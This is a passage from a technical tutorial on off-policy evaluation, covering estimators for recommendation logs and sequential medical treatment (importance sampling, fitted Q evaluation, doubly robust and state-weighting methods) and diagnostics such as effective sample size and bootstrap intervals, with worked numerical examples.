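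The *intersection* method evaluates the policy as if it could choose only among items that both generators propose. This assumes that the new items would do about as well as the shared ones. The *proxy* method groups each new item with similar old items and uses group weights to correct the reward model. Suppose users would click a new item 6% of the time and its closest old item 4% of the time, but the model predicts 5% and 3%. The ordinary doubly robust estimate for always showing the new item is 5%. The proxy method corrects this to 6% by adding the one percentage point by which the model underestimates the old item. The model only needs to predict the difference between the two items correctly.

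Wang and colleagues tested this on the ZOZOTOWN logs. They deleted every record for 40 of the 80 items from the random-recommendation data, then estimated the click rate of the site's learning algorithm over all 80. The root mean squared error was 0.13 percentage points for ordinary doubly robust estimation, 0.075 for the intersection method and 0.070 for the proxy method. The algorithm's real advantage over random choice was 0.15 points, so the ordinary method's error was nearly as large as that advantage and the proxy method's error was about half of it. Training the reward model on differences between items in the same group reduced the error further, from 0.071 to 0.046 points.

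| Share of items kept in the log | Doubly robust | Intersection | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.173 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 70% | 0.092 | 0.056 | 0.036 |
| 90% | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.057 |

*Root mean squared error in percentage points, with the items to keep chosen at random.*

The proxy method had the lowest error in every row, although it nearly tied with the intersection method at 50%. Oddly, it did best with the fewest items, which suggests that the results depend heavily on which items happened to remain. The deleted items also came from the same fashion catalogue as the rest. The method would still assign a proxy to a new kind of product, which may have no good one.

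Evidence about a new item can also come from other domains, such as other countries, hospitals or groups of users, where it has already been tried. In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025) cluster similar domains, use weighted records from the whole cluster to estimate the part of the reward that its members share, and use a reward model to estimate local differences. At least one domain in the cluster must have tried the item. The estimate is still biased if the model's errors in the other domains differ from its errors in the target domain.

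### CASP and policies the logs can't support

CASP responds to missing evidence by steering the choice away from policies that depend on it. For each candidate policy in a fixed set, it computes a doubly robust estimate and subtracts a penalty:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)-\lambda B(\pi),\qquad B(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_{g,a}\frac{\pi(g,a\mid x)^2}{\pi_0(g,a\mid x)}\Big].$$

Here $g$ is the generator and $a$ is the item. The *support burden* $B$ is the average squared importance weight. It is 1 for the logging policy and 100 for a policy that always makes a choice the logging policy made 1% of the time. For choices the logging policy never made, CASP replaces the zero in the denominator with one billionth, so the burden becomes very large.

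The usual warning signs, effective sample size and the largest weight, don't detect when the target policy chooses items that never appeared in the log. Both are calculated from logged records, and an item with no record has no weight. CASP calculates the burden from every action the target policy would take, including those missing from the log.

A test on the MovieLens film ratings shows the difference. The ratings did not record what users had been shown, so the study built an artificial two-stage logging system with four generators. Policies chosen by estimated value alone had an average estimate of 0.888, an effective sample size of 352 and a burden of 660 million. CASP's choices had a lower estimate of 0.831 and a smaller effective sample size of 213, but a burden of only 40. A selection rule modelled on the Amazon study reached the highest estimate, 0.898, and the largest effective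 sample size, 573, but about 64% of its recommendations involved combinations that the logging system would never have produced.

These values are estimates, so the rejected policies may have been better. In simulations with known values, CASP's choices averaged 0.715, slightly below the 0.718 from choosing by estimated value alone, with a burden of 27 instead of 31. The penalty also tends to rule policies out entirely rather than gradually trade burden against value. With $\lambda=0.05$, a burden of 660 million subtracts 33 million from a policy's score, while rewards lie between 0 and 1. On MovieLens, CASP rejected the unsupported policies at every positive $\lambda$ the study tried. A team could get much of the same protection by calculating how often each candidate would choose something the logging policy never could, and setting a limit on that share.

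## Treatments given in sequence

A treatment changes the patient's condition and so affects the doctors' next decision, whereas a recommendation to one visitor doesn't change the next visitor. In *Reinforcement learning*, a lecture at MIT, Johansson (2019) describes a sepsis patient who has trouble breathing. Doctors put the patient on a ventilator, then give a sedative because the ventilator is uncomfortable. The sedative may lower the patient's blood pressure, so they must then decide whether to raise it with another drug. Under a policy that avoids the ventilator, patients would be in different conditions at each later decision, and the logs contain few patients in those conditions.

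### A patient treated every four hours

Suppose doctors review a patient every four hours. At step $t$, the *state* $s_t$ is what the records show about the patient, such as vital signs, laboratory results and current drugs. It plays the role that context plays for single decisions. The doctors take an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ follows, and the patient moves to a new state. The whole series of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*, and three days of treatment make 18 steps. The value of a policy is its average total reward,

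$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\Big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, called the horizon. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward at the eighteenth step counts for 84% of its face value. Discounting keeps the total finite when treatment has no fixed end. If the only reward is survival after three days, analysts can set $\gamma$ to 1, as the examples below do unless they give another value.

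Many methods also rely on the *Markov assumption*, which says that the current state and action contain everything in the past that helps to predict what happens next:

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t)=P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The assumption fails if the state includes only the latest blood pressure, because a patient whose pressure is falling has worse prospects than one with the same reading whose pressure is rising. Johansson suggests adding recent states and actions to the current state, or training a model to summarise the history.

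Coverage and the absence of confounding must hold at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a programme of two home visits in which changes in a family's circumstances after the first visit affect both the chance of a second visit and the final outcome. A regression that ignored these changes estimated the second visit's effect at 1.43, when the true effect was 0.50.

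### Trajectory weights

To compare the methods, suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients who arrive with low blood pressure. The target policy gives a drug when pressure is low and withholds it when pressure is normal. At each of two steps, doctors' choices match this policy 60% of the time.

| First action | Pressure after four hours | Patients | Second action matched the policy | Survivors among these |
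|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Normal | 300 | 180 | 162 (90%) |
| Drug | Low | 300 | 180 | 108 (60%) |
| No drug | Normal | 100 | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| No drug | Low | 300 | 180 | 108 (60%) |

Under the target policy, every patient gets the drug first, and half then have normal pressure. The policy's value is therefore 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

*Trajectory-wise importance sampling* multiplies the total reward of patient $i$ by the product of the ratios at every step:

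$$\hat V_{\text{traj}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_{it},\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_0(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}.$$

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the patient's responses. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one trajectory probability is divided by the other, and only the ratios of the choice probabilities remain. In the example, 360 patients received the recommended treatment twice. Each has a weight of 1/0.6² ≈ 2.78, and 270 of them survived, so the estimated survival rate is 270 × 2.78/1,000 ≈ 75%.

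This method doesn't need the Markov assumption, provided that the propensities reflect everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. It becomes less reliable as the number of treatment steps grows. The next table assumes 10,000 patients, a deterministic target policy, and doctors who take the action the policy recommends 60% of the time at each step.

| Steps | Time | Patients who match throughout | Weight of each |
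|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 6,000 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1 day | 467 | 21 |
| 10 | 40 hours | 60 | 165 |
| 18 | 3 days | 1 | 9,846 |

After three days, the estimate depends on about one patient. There is a 36% chance that no patient matches, which makes the estimated survival rate 0%. If one patient matches and survives, the estimate is 98%. If two do, it is 197%.

Errors in the propensities also multiply. If a model of the doctors' choices estimates a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.60 at every step, a matching patient's weight is nearly five times too large after 18 steps.

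*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an error bound that grows with $\sqrt{C^H/n}$, where $C$ is the largest possible ratio at a single step. This growth is harmless only if the two policies are very similar. For example, a target policy that took the recommended action 63% of the time instead of 60% would produce a weight of at most about 2.4 over 18 steps. Trajectory weights therefore can work for evaluating small changes to current practice over a few days, but rarely for evaluating a new treatment strategy.

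### Per-decision and weighted importance sampling

A decision on the third day can't affect a reward on the first. *Per-decision importance sampling* therefore weights each reward by the ratios up to that step only:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,w_{i,1:t}\,r_{it},\qquad w_{i,1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{ik}\mid s_{ik})}{\pi_0(a_{ik}\mid s_{ik})}.$$

The estimate remains unbiased because the omitted ratios average 1. If rewards are given every four hours for improvement in organ function, the first day's rewards have weights of at most 21 in the table above, instead of 9,846. If the only reward is survival at the end, this formula gives the same estimate as trajectory weighting.

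*Weighted importance sampling* applies self-normalisation to whole trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\sum_t\gamma^{\,t-1}r_{it}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Analysts can also normalise the per-decision weights separately at each step. Either version prevents impossible estimates such as a survival rate of 197%, but introduces some bias. Neither makes up for a lack of matching patients. If only one patient matches for three days, the estimate is that patient's outcome, 0% or 100%, and if nobody matches, there is no estimate.

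When the target policy is partly random, weighted estimates from small logs tend to be biased toward the value of the doctors' own policy. If the log held a single patient, that patient's weight would cancel, and the average estimate would equal the value of the doctors' policy.

### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) replaces the weights with a series of regressions. It estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect if doctors take action $a$ in state $s$ now and follow the target policy afterwards. This quantity satisfies the Bellman equation,

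$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')\;\Big|\;s,a\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Analysts start at the last step and fit a model that predicts the final reward from the final state and action. They then move back one step and fit a model to the reward there plus the previous model's prediction for the next state:

$$\hat Q_t=\arg\min_f\sum_i\Big(f(s_{it},a_{it})-r_{it}-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{i,t+1})\,\hat Q_{t+1}(s_{i,t+1},a')\Big)^2.$$

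At the first step, they average the predictions for the target policy's actions over all patients' starting states to get the estimated value.

In the example, of the 240 patients who had normal pressure at the second step and got no drug, 216 (90%) survived. Of the 360 who had low pressure and got the drug, 216 (60%) survived. At the first step, 600 patients got the drug. Half of them then had normal pressure and half had low pressure, so their average predicted survival is 75%. Each regression used the 600 patients who received the recommended treatment at that step, regardless of their treatment at the other step. With 10,000 patients and 18 steps, each regression would still use about 6,000 patients, while trajectory weighting would use about one.

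This efficient use of data depends on the Markov assumption. Suppose four hours without the drug does hidden damage, so that only 72 of the last group's 180 patients survive instead of 108. FQE pools this group with the patients who got the drug early, predicts 50% survival for everyone with low pressure who gets the drug, and estimates the policy's value at 70%. Trajectory weighting does not use this group, so its estimate is still 75%.

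FQE also needs a suitable regression model. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy that the method can diverge even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the right answer. Suppose there are two states, and every patient moves to the second and stays there. The reward is always zero, so the true future reward is zero in both states. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and predicts $\theta$ in the first state and $2\theta$ in the second. If the log contains both states equally often and $\gamma$ is 0.95, each round of regression multiplies $\theta$ by 1.14, so any nonzero starting guess grows without limit.

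Both states lead to the second one, so each regression must fit the same number in both states, which this model cannot do. The usual guarantees for FQE assume *Bellman completeness*, meaning that the model can fit every target that arises. A more flexible model doesn't always help, because it can also produce more complicated targets for the next round.

*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) gives more weight in the regressions to states and actions that the target policy would reach often. In the two-state example, a patient who starts in the first state spends 5% of discounted time there and 95% in the second. With those weights, each round multiplies $\theta$ by 0.96, and the estimate converges to zero, the correct value. However, analysts must estimate these shares from the log, and errors in them add to the error of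 the result.

The records must cover the states the target policy would reach and the actions it would take there. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) predicts a value even for a dose that no doctor gave, and its regressions carry any error in that prediction back to the first step. Analysts can't simply check these predictions on held-out data, because the records don't contain the true future reward under the target policy.

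### Simulating the patients

A *model-based* estimate uses the log to build a simulator. Analysts fit one model for the next state, $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$, and another for the reward, $\hat r(s,a)$. They then draw starting states from the records, let the target policy treat $M$ simulated patients, and average the results:

$$\hat V_{\text{model}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\hat r(\tilde s_{mt},\tilde a_{mt}).$$

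The tildes mark simulated states and actions. In the two-step example, a simulator based on the observed frequencies gives 75%, the same as FQE. With few states and no restrictions on the models, the two methods are equivalent. One simulator can evaluate every target policy, while FQE needs a new series of regressions for each. Doctors can also inspect the simulated patients and object to implausible ones.

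The method needs the Markov assumption, coverage of the relevant states and actions, and an accurate model of how patients change. Small errors in that model accumulate over time. Suppose patients have a 3% chance of sudden deterioration in each four-hour period, but the simulator uses 2%. Then 58% of patients actually get through three days without deteriorating, while the simulator predicts 70%.

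Simulators are also trained to predict details that may not affect the choice between policies. *DT²* (2026) therefore tunes patient simulators, known as digital twins, to reproduce the differences between policies' values. Since the true values are unknown, it estimates those differences with FQE, so errors in FQE can make the simulator wrong too.

### Sequential doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator for sequences starts from the FQE prediction and corrects it at every step:

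$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat V(s_{i1})+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}w_{i,1:t}\big(r_{it}+\gamma\hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{it},a_{it})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions, and $\hat V$ is zero after the last step. The bracket on the right is the difference between the model's prediction and what happened one step later.

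In the case with hidden damage, FQE gave 70% because it predicted 50% survival for patients with low pressure who got the drug. Among the 180 such patients who had also got the drug as their first treatment, it predicted 90 survivors, but 108 survived. The 18 extra survivors each have a weight of 2.78, so together they add 5 percentage points to the 70%. The other corrections are zero, so the estimate is the correct 75%.

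As with single decisions, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right, but with a sequence of treatments this has to hold at every step. The estimate doesn't correct for unmeasured confounding.

The corrections use the same cumulative weights as per-decision importance sampling, so long horizons are still a problem. Suppose FQE predicts 80% survival for the one patient out of 10,000 who matches for 18 steps, and that patient dies. The last correction alone lowers the estimate by 0.8 × 9,846/10,000, or 79 percentage points. As with clicks, even perfect predictions of the average outcome wouldn't prevent this.

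Analysts therefore often limit the weights' influence. One variant normalises them at each step. Another, called MAGIC, combines estimates that each apply the weights for a different number of steps and use the FQE prediction for the rest. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* clips the cumulative ratios, averages three separately fitted FQE models, and repeats the analysis without clipping as a check.

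### Weighting states instead of trajectories

Jiang and Xie use a simple case to show how much data trajectory weights can waste. A patient's state never changes, and doctors choose between two treatments by coin flip at each step. Over 18 steps, only one trajectory in 262,144 matches a policy that always gives the first treatment, even though half of all recorded decisions provide evidence of that treatment's effect.

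*State-weighting* estimators, also known as marginalised importance sampling, use this information. Let $d_t^\pi(s)$ be the share of patients who would be in state $s$ at step $t$ under policy $\pi$. The estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{state}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s_{it})}{d_t^{\pi_0}(s_{it})}\,\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_0(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}\,r_{it}.$$

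The first ratio corrects for how often patients reach the state, and the second corrects for the choice made there. In the coin-flip case, the first ratio is always 1, so no weight exceeds 2, however long treatment lasts.

In the hospital example, 40% of patients had normal pressure at the second step, but 50% would have had it under the target policy. Their state ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and dividing by the 60% chance of the recommended action gives a weight of 2.08. Patients with low pressure have a weight of (0.5/0.6)/0.6 = 1.39. After weighting, the 216 survivors in each group count as a total of 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. As with FQE, the estimate uses 600 patients instead of 360.

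Xie, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* that the state ratio equals the average trajectory weight, up to that point, of everyone who reaches the state. For example, among the 400 patients with normal pressure, the 300 who got the drug first each have a weight of 1/0.6 and the other 100 have a weight of zero, so the average is 1.25. Averaging removes variation that doesn't affect what happens next, so it can't make any single step's contribution noisier. The total over several steps usually becomes more precise too, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

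But the method relies on the Markov assumption. When late treatment causes hidden damage, state weighting gives 70%, the same wrong answer as FQE. Analysts could guard against this error by including the full history in the state, but then hardly any two patients would share a state, and the weights would become trajectory weights again. The state therefore has to be detailed enough to predict the future but coarse enough for many patients to share.

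The state ratios are also unknown. With a few dozen states, analysts can calculate them by counting how patients move from one state to the next. With continuous measurements, they have to learn the ratios with a model. Many such methods train two models against each other, one for the ratios and one for future rewards, and assume that each can represent the true function. These methods don't have to assume Bellman completeness, but Jiang and Xie report that they are difficult to train with neural networks, which has kept them from becoming popular.

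### What the Caltech benchmark found

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of experiments with 33 methods in eight simulated environments. No method was best in every condition. MAGIC with FQE came within 10% of the best result in 30% of conditions, FQE alone in 24%, a state-weighting method in 19%, and doubly robust estimation with normalised weights and FQE in 18%. Among methods that used only importance weights, the per-decision version with normalised weights was usually best.

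| Condition | What tended to work |
|---|---|
| Little data | FQE |
| Long horizon and few distinct states | State weighting |
| Images as input and a long horizon | FQE, with learned simulators far behind |
| State leaves out relevant information | Doubly robust and blended methods |
| Random outcomes and little data | FQE and similar regressions, often ahead of their doubly robust versions |
| Unknown propensities and little data | Regression methods without weights |

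Doubly robust methods regained their advantage with more data. The benchmark results also showed that differences between policies can increase error more than a longer horizon does, contrary to the view that horizon matters most. Two harder versions of an easy task had the same largest possible trajectory weight. Lengthening the horizon made the error about 10 times larger, while making the policies less alike made it about 100 times larger. Even for a short course of treatment, the error can therefore be large if the new policy differs greatly from the doctors' practice.

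The environments were abstract graphs, grid mazes, a car on a hill and an Atari driving game. The logging policies always had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, which is rarely true in hospital data. Even so, none of the regression methods clearly beat the simple average of the logged rewards in the driving game, which ran for 1,000 steps.

### Later comparisons

Xie and colleagues tested a form of state weighting in two sepsis simulators. The next table gives the root mean squared errors.

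| Estimator | Sepsis simulator | ICU-Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory weights | 2.14 | 0.412 |
| Trajectory weights, normalised | 0.291 | 0.053 |
| State weights | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| State weights, normalised | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| FQE | not reported | 0.323 |
| Doubly robust | not reported | 0.351 |
| DualDICE (learned state ratios) | 0.264 | 0.759 |

FQE performed strongly in the Caltech benchmark but badly on ICU-Sepsis. Its estimates were too low by 0.322 on average but had a standard deviation of only 0.018, so repeating the analysis on new data would not have revealed the error. DualDICE was also consistently wrong, partly because it is designed for processes without a fixed end. The success of the state weights deserves some caution, because both simulators satisfy the Markov assumption by construction and have states that analysts can count.

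Importance sampling remains competitive when there are few decisions. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) found that a per-decision version was a strong choice in a maze with short horizons and five possible moves, although the paper itself proposes a form of FQE for longer tasks.

With real intensive-care records, analysts don't know a policy's true value, but they can check whether the evaluation methods agree. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, evaluated six policies with both weighted importance sampling and FQE. When survival and a short stay counted equally, importance sampling ranked one policy third and a policy that imitated the doctors last, and FQE reversed the two. Importance sampling estimated the first policy's value at 0.874, with a confidence interval 0.387 wide. FQE estimated it at 0.255, with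 an interval only 0.002 wide. Given how far apart the estimates are, the narrow interval can't be taken as a sign of accuracy.

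## Checking whether an estimate can be trusted

An off-policy estimate can look precise and still be far from the target policy's true value. Nobody knows that value, so analysts check the weights and the estimates for signs of error. The table lists the usual checks in the order an evaluator would run them.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight near 1 | Wrong propensities, missing coverage | Errors that cancel out, confounding |
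| Largest weight | One record that dominates the estimate | Large weights that this log happens to lack |
| Share of weights clipped | Heavy reliance on clipping | Moderate weights that multiply over many steps |
| Effective sample size | Too little information overall | Actions that never appear in the log |
| Results by subgroup | Thin evidence where the policies differ | Groups nobody thought to examine |
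| Agreement between estimators | An assumption that fails for one method only | A false assumption that all the methods share |
| Recovering the logging policy's known value | Faulty code, a poor reward model | Errors in fitted propensities |

### Average weight, largest weight and clipping

With correct propensities and complete coverage, the weights should average close to 1. The two-ad log's average of 1.078 is more than three standard errors above that, so the team should look for a fault before going further. Serious errors in the propensities are easier to see. For example, if an analyst wrongly assumed that the site chose its ads by coin flip, the weights would average 0.53.

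Such faults happen in production. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft system that seeded its random choices with the user's ID and query, so a user who repeated a question saw the same options. At one point the ID began arriving empty for a large share of the data, and the offline results stopped matching the live ones. The team then added statistical tests to detect such problems.

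The average weight can be far below 1 even when every propensity is correct. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues calculated this average for a policy that fills product slots at random, using a log of 103 million Criteo ads with one to six slots each.

| Slots in the ad | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
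| Average weight | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Margin of the 99% interval | ±0.01 | ±0.05 | ±0.09 | ±0.39 | ±0.12 | ±0.07 |

Only the very wide interval for four slots contains 1. The likely reason is that some product combinations have enormous weights but almost never occur. The average is therefore too low in most logs, which contain none of these combinations, and far too high in the rare log that contains one. Self-normalising doesn't solve this. The self-normalised estimate of the random policy's click rate on five-slot ads is 1.57%, above the logging policy's 1.26%, although the random policy does worse on one-slot ads, where the estimates are much more reliable.

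Passing the check is weak evidence, since the popularity-based propensities that Jeunen and London studied also pass it. Analysts should also run it on the policy they want to evaluate. In the same five-slot data, a policy that chose at random only one time in 64 had an average weight of 0.99.

The next check is the largest weight as a share of the total. In the two-ad log this is 8 out of 10,778, or 0.07%, which is harmless. If one patient had half the total weight, that patient's survival or death would move a self-normalised survival estimate by 50 percentage points. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which presents methods for evaluating language-model systems, also fits a *tail index* to the largest weights. The index measures how quickly weights become rarer as they get larger. If it is below 2, the weights behave as if their variance were infinite, and ordinary standard errors are unreliable.

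Teams that clip should report both how many weights they clipped and how much weight this removed. With a limit of 4, clipping affects 11% of the records in the two-ad log but removes 41% of the total weight. In a sequence of treatments, a few patients can hold most of the weight even when few ratios are clipped. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20. For a policy that picked doses at random, fewer than 1% of the ratios reached a limit, but after each patient's ratios were multiplied over their stay, one patient out of 500 held 99% of the total weight.

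### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* (ESS) combines all the weights into one figure:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted data. It equals the full number of records if all the weights are equal, and 1 if one record holds all the weight. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) notes that the idea comes from survey research, where the statistician Leslie Kish described it in 1965.

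In the two-ad log, the weights sum to 10,778 and their squares sum to 70,840, so the ESS is 10,778²/70,840, or about 1,640, compared with 10,000 logged records. An estimate from running the target policy live for 1,640 impressions would have a standard error of 0.65 percentage points, close to the SNIPS estimate's 0.69 points.

The match isn't always this good, because the formula doesn't use rewards. At the streaming service where the target policy showed an unpopular programme to 20% of users, the ESS is about 2,150 of 10,000. A live run with 2,150 observations would have a standard error of 0.95 points, but the standard error is 1.44 points for SNIPS and 0.66 for IPS. ESS also doesn't account for actions that never appear in the log, as the MovieLens test of CASP showed.

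Karampatziakis and colleagues show how small the ESS can become under ordinary epsilon-greedy logging. Suppose there are 20 actions and the logging policy picks at random 10% of the time, so each action other than its top-ranked one has a propensity of 0.005. A new policy picks the same top-ranked action in half of all contexts and another action in the rest. In a log of 10,000 records, the logged action will match one of the new policy's other choices about 25 times, and each of those records has a weight of 200. Together they carry half the total weight, and the ESS is about 100. The team got better estimates by exploring mainly among plausible actions. It also found that penalising new policies for differing from the logging policy could raise the ESS fivefold, with little effect on the average reward.

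*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested how well ESS predicts real errors for policies that treat a fixed share of people, such as the customers most likely to respond to an offer. The test covered 540 combinations of datasets, target policies, budgets and logging policies. Given one case where IPS was off by more than 10% and one where it was not, ESS ranked them correctly 85% of the time. However, the most useful ESS threshold depended on the size of the log, so a threshold from one project may not suit another.

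ESS was much less useful for comparing candidate policies on the same log, which is what most teams want to do. When Li ranked 12 candidates on each of 450 logs, the typical correlation between ESS and error was only −0.11. ESS helps more with deciding which log to collect or whether an evaluation is feasible.

Estimated propensities can make ESS misleading. When Li replaced the true propensities with one overall treatment rate, the share of correct rankings fell from 85% to 5%. With a constant propensity, ESS measures only how often the logged action matches the target policy's choice. Matches were most common where the true propensities were most extreme, which is also where the constant was least accurate.

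### Results by subgroup

The overall effective sample size (ESS) can be large even when there is little data on the cases where the two policies differ. For example, suppose a hospital has records of 9,500 mild cases and 500 severe ones. The target policy treats mild cases just as the doctors do, so their weights are all 1. In severe cases, it always gives a drug that the doctors gave 2% of the time, so ten patients have a weight of 50 and the other 490 have a weight of 0. The ESS is about 2,900 out of 10,000, but the policies differ only in severe cases, so the estimated uplift depends on those ten patients.

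Evaluators should therefore calculate the effective sample size and the estimate separately for groups such as severe cases, new users or rare products, and especially for cases where the two policies choose differently. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) argues that weights alone don't show which kinds of patients most influence an estimate. Its method models doctors' choices by comparing each patient with a small set of typical past cases, so clinicians can see which situations receive large weights and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

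Small groups give noisy results, and about one in twenty can be expected to look unusual at the 5% level by chance. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the estimates.

### Agreement between estimators

Estimates based on different assumptions should agree if all the assumptions hold. For the two ads, if the direct method's model wrongly predicts 5% for both, the method gives 5.0%, while SNIPS gives 7.45%. The team can tell from the gap that something is wrong, but not which method to believe.

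*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after stroke, set a limit of 0.02 on the difference between its doubly robust and FQE estimates. The difference was 0.055 with the original reward, which failed the check, and 0.007 with a reward adjusted for confounding, which passed.

Agreement between methods is informative only if one could be wrong while the others were right. When the hospital's records omit severity, IPS, the direct method and doubly robust estimation all give the same wrong mortality. In the example with hidden damage, FQE and state weighting agree on a wrong value because both rely on the Markov assumption. Doubly robust estimates also tend to stay close to FQE's because they start from its predictions.

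### Recovering the logging policy's known value

The logs record how well the logging policy did, so an estimator can be tested on that policy's value. A direct method that fails this test is unreliable, as with the 21% overestimate that Dudík and colleagues found. A platform can also test its propensities by running the old policy's code on the stored contexts and dividing the resulting probabilities by the recorded ones. This gives weights that should all be 1. If some are not, the code or the stored context has probably changed since the decisions were made.

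IPS passes this check automatically when the propensities come from a fitted model. A hospital has no code that gives its doctors' treatment probabilities, so the analyst uses the fitted probabilities both as the logging policy and as the policy to evaluate. Each weight is then a number divided by itself, or 1, so the estimate equals the average recorded reward. An analyst who assumed that the website chose its ads by coin flip would get weights of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and recover the current click rate of 5.33% exactly, even though the propensities are badly wrong. The sepsis study reports a perfect ESS for its model of the doctors and rightly calls this "an implementation identity" rather than a validation.

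A more demanding test is to estimate the value of a different policy whose value is also known, for example because it ran in the other arm of an earlier A/B test. Hospitals rarely have such a policy. They can learn more about the propensities by checking on held-out patients whether the fitted treatment probabilities are calibrated.

### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated logs. The simplest procedure takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For SNIPS in the two-ad log, this gives 7.45% ± 1.3 points, or about 6.1% to 8.8%. The whole interval lies above the current policy's 5.33%.

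This procedure assumes that estimates from many logs would follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a few records have huge weights. In the example of 10,000 patients treated for three days, if no patient matches the target policy on all three days, IPS estimates survival at 0% with a standard error of 0, so the interval has no width. If one patient matches and survives, the interval runs from −95% to 291%. Even in less extreme cases, a log that happens to lack heavily weighted rewards gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval.

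The *bootstrap* produces an interval without assuming that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve. The analyst draws records at random from the log, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the log, and recalculates the estimate. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When the log has several records per person, the analyst must draw all of a person's records together, because they resemble each other.

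Resampling can't supply records that the log lacks. If no patient's treatment matches the target policy, every resample gives an estimate of 0%. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) proves that bootstrap intervals for the direct method are valid with enough data and coverage, but adds that real datasets often lack both. The bootstrap also doesn't correct bias. In the tests of *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026), the intervals were biased too, so how often they contained the true value depended strongly on the accuracy of the estimates.

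Many studies fit their models once and resample only the patients, which leaves out much of the uncertainty. In the two-ad example, the direct method with observed click rates predicts 7.4% for every visitor, so with a fixed model every resample gives exactly 7.4% and the interval has zero width. Recalculating the two click rates in each resample gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. In Li's benchmark, the direct method's intervals with fixed models contained the true value 89% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

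The sepsis study also holds its models fixed, and discloses this. It draws survivors and non-survivors separately, so every resample has the same number of deaths. This leaves out another source of variation, since the number of deaths in a hospital's records is partly due to chance.

Refitting everything on each resample is slower but reflects the estimate's uncertainty more faithfully. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, repeat FQE on each resample and prove that this recovers the distribution of the error in large samples. They use smaller resamples to make it about ten times faster. For problems with few states, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates new logs from fitted models of the patients and the logging policy, and repeats the estimate on each new log. Both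 methods need coverage and a large sample.

### High-confidence lower bounds

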